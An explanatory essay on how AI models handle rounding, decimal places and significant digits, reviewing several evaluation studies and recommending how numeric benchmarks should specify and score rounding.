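A spreadsheet makes it easy to round only at the end, because the software carries about 15 digits from cell to cell. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. They attributed 44% of wrong final numbers to misread instructions and 28% to poor professional judgment. Rounding was not among the five main causes.

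### Decimal places or significant digits?

Rounding partial results to a set number of significant digits is usually safer than rounding them to a set number of decimal places. The calculation (7 ÷ 6,100) × 85,000 has the same answer as the one above, 97.5410, but its quotient is 0.001147541. Rounding the quotient to four decimal places gives 0.0011, which has only two significant digits, and the product becomes 93.5. Rounding it to four significant digits gives 0.001148, and the product becomes 97.58. Since 1.148 × 85 is also 97.58, the rounding error no longer depends on the size of the quotient.

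Older language models often confused significant digits with decimal places. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse. One of the 11 winners was Sig Figs, a set of 20,897 multiple-choice questions. In a typical question, the model must round 93786.33378597 to 2 significant digits and choose between 94000 and 93786.33, which is the number rounded to two decimal places. People who checked a sample agreed with the answer key 99.5% of the time.

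The smallest models in every family scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Larger models in most families scored well below that because they chose the decimal-place answer more often than the correct one. Meta's OPT and DeepMind's Chinchilla stayed near 50%. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models could not round at all, while larger ones could round to decimal places and did so even when the question asked for a similar but harder kind of rounding.

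That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that a model could pick the wrong option just because it repeats text from the question. In the published example, that option is also the first seven digits of the number in the question. The models only had to choose an option, so the task doesn't show that they would have written 93786.33 themselves. Every model that McKenzie and colleagues tested with solved examples in the prompt did worse than it did without them.

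The trend reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the contest's 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, accuracy on six of the tasks fell and then rose again. McKenzie and colleagues describe PaLM's recovery on Sig Figs as strong.

Two years later, models still had trouble when they had to write the rounded number. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested models on 17 number tasks, including rounding to a set number of significant digits, and required direct answers. They call the rounding results unsatisfactory, even though their models included GPT-4o. There seems to be no published rerun of Sig Figs on a model from 2025 or 2026. A current frontier model would probably do well on the two-option version, but that is a guess.

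### How often do models break a rounding instruction?

Nobody seems to have published a clean rate for how often models follow rounding instructions. The closest attempt is by Reddy and colleagues, who sorted wrong answers by cause in January 2026. They classed a failure to follow a requirement, such as rounding to three decimal places, as an *instruction error*, a wrong value as an *arithmetic error*, and a right value with the wrong separators as a *formatting error*. A fourth category covered replies with no valid answer.

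Nearly all the errors on American-style numbers were arithmetic. But the four larger models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) often made instruction errors when the same numbers used European or Indian separators, as in 922.436,38 or 9,22,436.38, and they had to reply in the same style. Naming the separators in the prompt barely helped. Adding two solved examples removed most of the instruction errors, although Llama still made many.

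Reddy and colleagues show these shares in a chart and do not separate rounding from the other output instructions. Many of their problems also need no rounding. In the sum 22,436.447 + 4,359, the answer already has three decimals, so a model follows the instruction unless it drops or adds a digit. Only some products and most divisions, such as 9,628,240 ÷ 4,847 = 1,986.433, need rounding.

Examples helped in Reddy and colleagues' tests but hurt on Sig Figs. Their examples showed a finished number in the required form, which a model can copy. A Sig Figs example ended in the letter A or B, which gives a model much less information about what "significant" means. The models were also several years apart, so either difference could explain the opposite results.

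### Why two studies disagree about rounding errors

Herambourg and colleagues reported much larger figures in late 2025. They tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 500 everyday questions about topics such as loans, body mass and physics. The models got between 45% and 63% right. Of the wrong answers, 34.7% had a precision or rounding error and 33.4% had a calculation error. Roughly 16% of all answers therefore had a precision or rounding error.

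This rate doesn't measure how often models broke rounding instructions, though, because most of the published questions did not say how many decimals to give. If a model gave too few, the testers asked it once for more, then required an exact match with the number that Omni Calculator, the company behind the test, displays on its website. So most of these errors were probably wrong digits rather than missing ones.

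In one example of a final rounding error, Gemini correctly calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but gave 31.8 instead of 31.9.

Some of the explanations also look unreliable. In one question, a 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month until age 67 and earns 7% a year. Omni's answer is $1,009,919.76 and Grok's is $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues point out that Grok wrote 40,000 × 1.07³² as $348,659 instead of $348,610.83. But that error is only $48, while the answers differ by $46,291.62, which is exactly 7% of the $661,308.93 that the monthly savings contribute to Omni's total. Grok evidently assumed that each year's $6,000 goes in at the start of the year, while Omni's calculator puts it in at the end. The question doesn't specify the timing, so the difference comes from an assumption, not an arithmetic error.

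The medical study, *From Scores to Steps*, found almost no rounding errors. It graded formulas, arithmetic and rounding separately on 940 clinical calculations. A language model assigned the error labels, and an answer could get more than one. The table shows counts for Llama 3.1 8B with different kinds of help.

| Help given to the model | Formula errors | Arithmetic errors | Rounding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
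| Step-by-step prompt only | 757 | 426 | 11 |
| One solved example | 295 | 455 | 5 |
| Python code, no formula lookup | 776 | 91 | 17 |
| Formula lookup, no code | 211 | 318 | 35 |
| Formula lookup and code | 170 | 74 | 22 |

With the step-by-step prompt, the model's answers received 2,460 labels. Formula errors made up 31% of them, arithmetic errors 17% and rounding errors 0.4%. Most of the rest marked values that the model misread or left out.

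Rounding errors doubled from 11 to 22 when the model could look up formulas and run code, although every other kind of error fell. The study attributes this to its strict tolerance, but the tolerance was the same with and without these tools. A likelier reason is that an error is labeled as rounding only when rounding alone puts the answer outside the tolerance. An answer with the wrong formula is already far off, so a rounding mistake in it can be counted only once the formula is right.

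The count of 11 may also be too low. The study describes a tolerance of 0.005 for answers with two or more decimals, but its published instructions for the model that judged final answers allow rounding to the nearest whole number. The labels are also unreliable. On a sample of 46 answers, the labelling model agreed with medical experts about precision errors 79.4% of the time, compared with 93.5% for non-experts.

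The gap between 0.4% and 34.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well models round. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, often chose the wrong formula and was scored leniently on digits, while the five chatbots mostly chose the right method but had to get every displayed digit right. As models improve, rounding will probably account for a larger share of the remaining errors, because the other errors disappear first.

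Looser scoring does not remove arithmetic errors either. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) examines the same medical benchmark with its original rule, which accepts any answer within 5% of the true value. Results for powers and logarithms of decimals still often fell outside that range. When the researchers gave GLM-4.6V the formulas and some guidance, 18.0% of its answers were wrong, mostly because it misread a value or calculated imprecisely.

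### Is 1.15 a right answer?

For 70 ÷ 61, an answer of 1.15 fails both MATH 401's tolerance and exact match to four decimals. The table scores 1.15 in four other ways and compares it with 1.1475.

| Scoring rule | 1.15 | 1.1475 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 0.001 | wrong | right |
| Exact match to four decimals | wrong | right |
| Within 5% of the true value | right | right |
| Relative error | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
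| Share of the digits of 1.1475 that match | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic score over 15 digits | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The 5% rule accepts anything from 1.091 to 1.204, and it can also accept an answer reached by a wrong method. In an example from *From Scores to Steps*, a model used the wrong formula to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar. It got 135.432 instead of 137.248, but the original benchmark accepted any answer from 130.39 to 144.11.

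Yang and colleagues count matching digits, lining up decimals from the left and treating missing digits as errors, so 1.15 matches only two of the five digits in 1.1475. This measure can also score absurd answers too highly. In their example, 425.925535321 scores 0.62 against a true value of 31415.92653582, although it is 74 times too small.

The logarithmic score is like the one in Kreitner and colleagues' 15-digit test. It divides the error by the sum of the reply and the true value, takes the negative base-10 logarithm, and divides by 15. With ordinary relative error, 1.15 would get 0.18 instead of 0.20. The score suits a prompt that asks for 15 digits, but if the prompt asks for four decimals, a reply of 1.1475 gets only 0.32 even though it is exactly what the prompt asked for. Averaging such scores would make a model that follows the instruction look bad at division.

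Relative error has an advantage for calculations with several steps, because multiplying a result by an exact number doesn't change it. When a quotient of 1.15 is multiplied by 85 to give 97.75, the absolute error grows from 0.0025 to 0.209, but the relative error stays at 0.002. A fixed absolute tolerance is therefore 85 times stricter about the division in the longer problem.

### What a test should specify

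A prompt should state how many decimal places or significant digits to round to, and that rounding applies only to the final answer. "Keep full precision in your working" is good advice for code or a spreadsheet, but a model that writes its working as text can't write every digit of 70/61 (1.147540983…). The prompt should instead ask for a minimum precision, such as eight significant digits, or let the model keep the fraction until the last step.

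A right answer can also be marked wrong because of its format or how it rounds a tie. The prompt should specify whether 5.25 must be written as 5.2500 and which separators to use, because a German reader would read 1.148 as 1,148. It should also give a rule for exact ties. Rounded to two decimal places, 0.125 becomes 0.13 under the rule taught in school, but Python's ordinary rounding function gives 0.12, and many testers compute their answer keys in Python.

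The scorer should check separately whether the reply has the requested number of decimals and whether it matches the true value rounded to however many decimals the reply gives. Suppose the prompt asks for 70 ÷ 61 to four decimal places. A reply of 1.1475 passes both checks. Replies of 1.15 and 1.14754 break the instruction but are correct to two and five decimals. A reply of 1.1476 follows the instruction but gets the arithmetic wrong. Exact match would score the last three replies the same.
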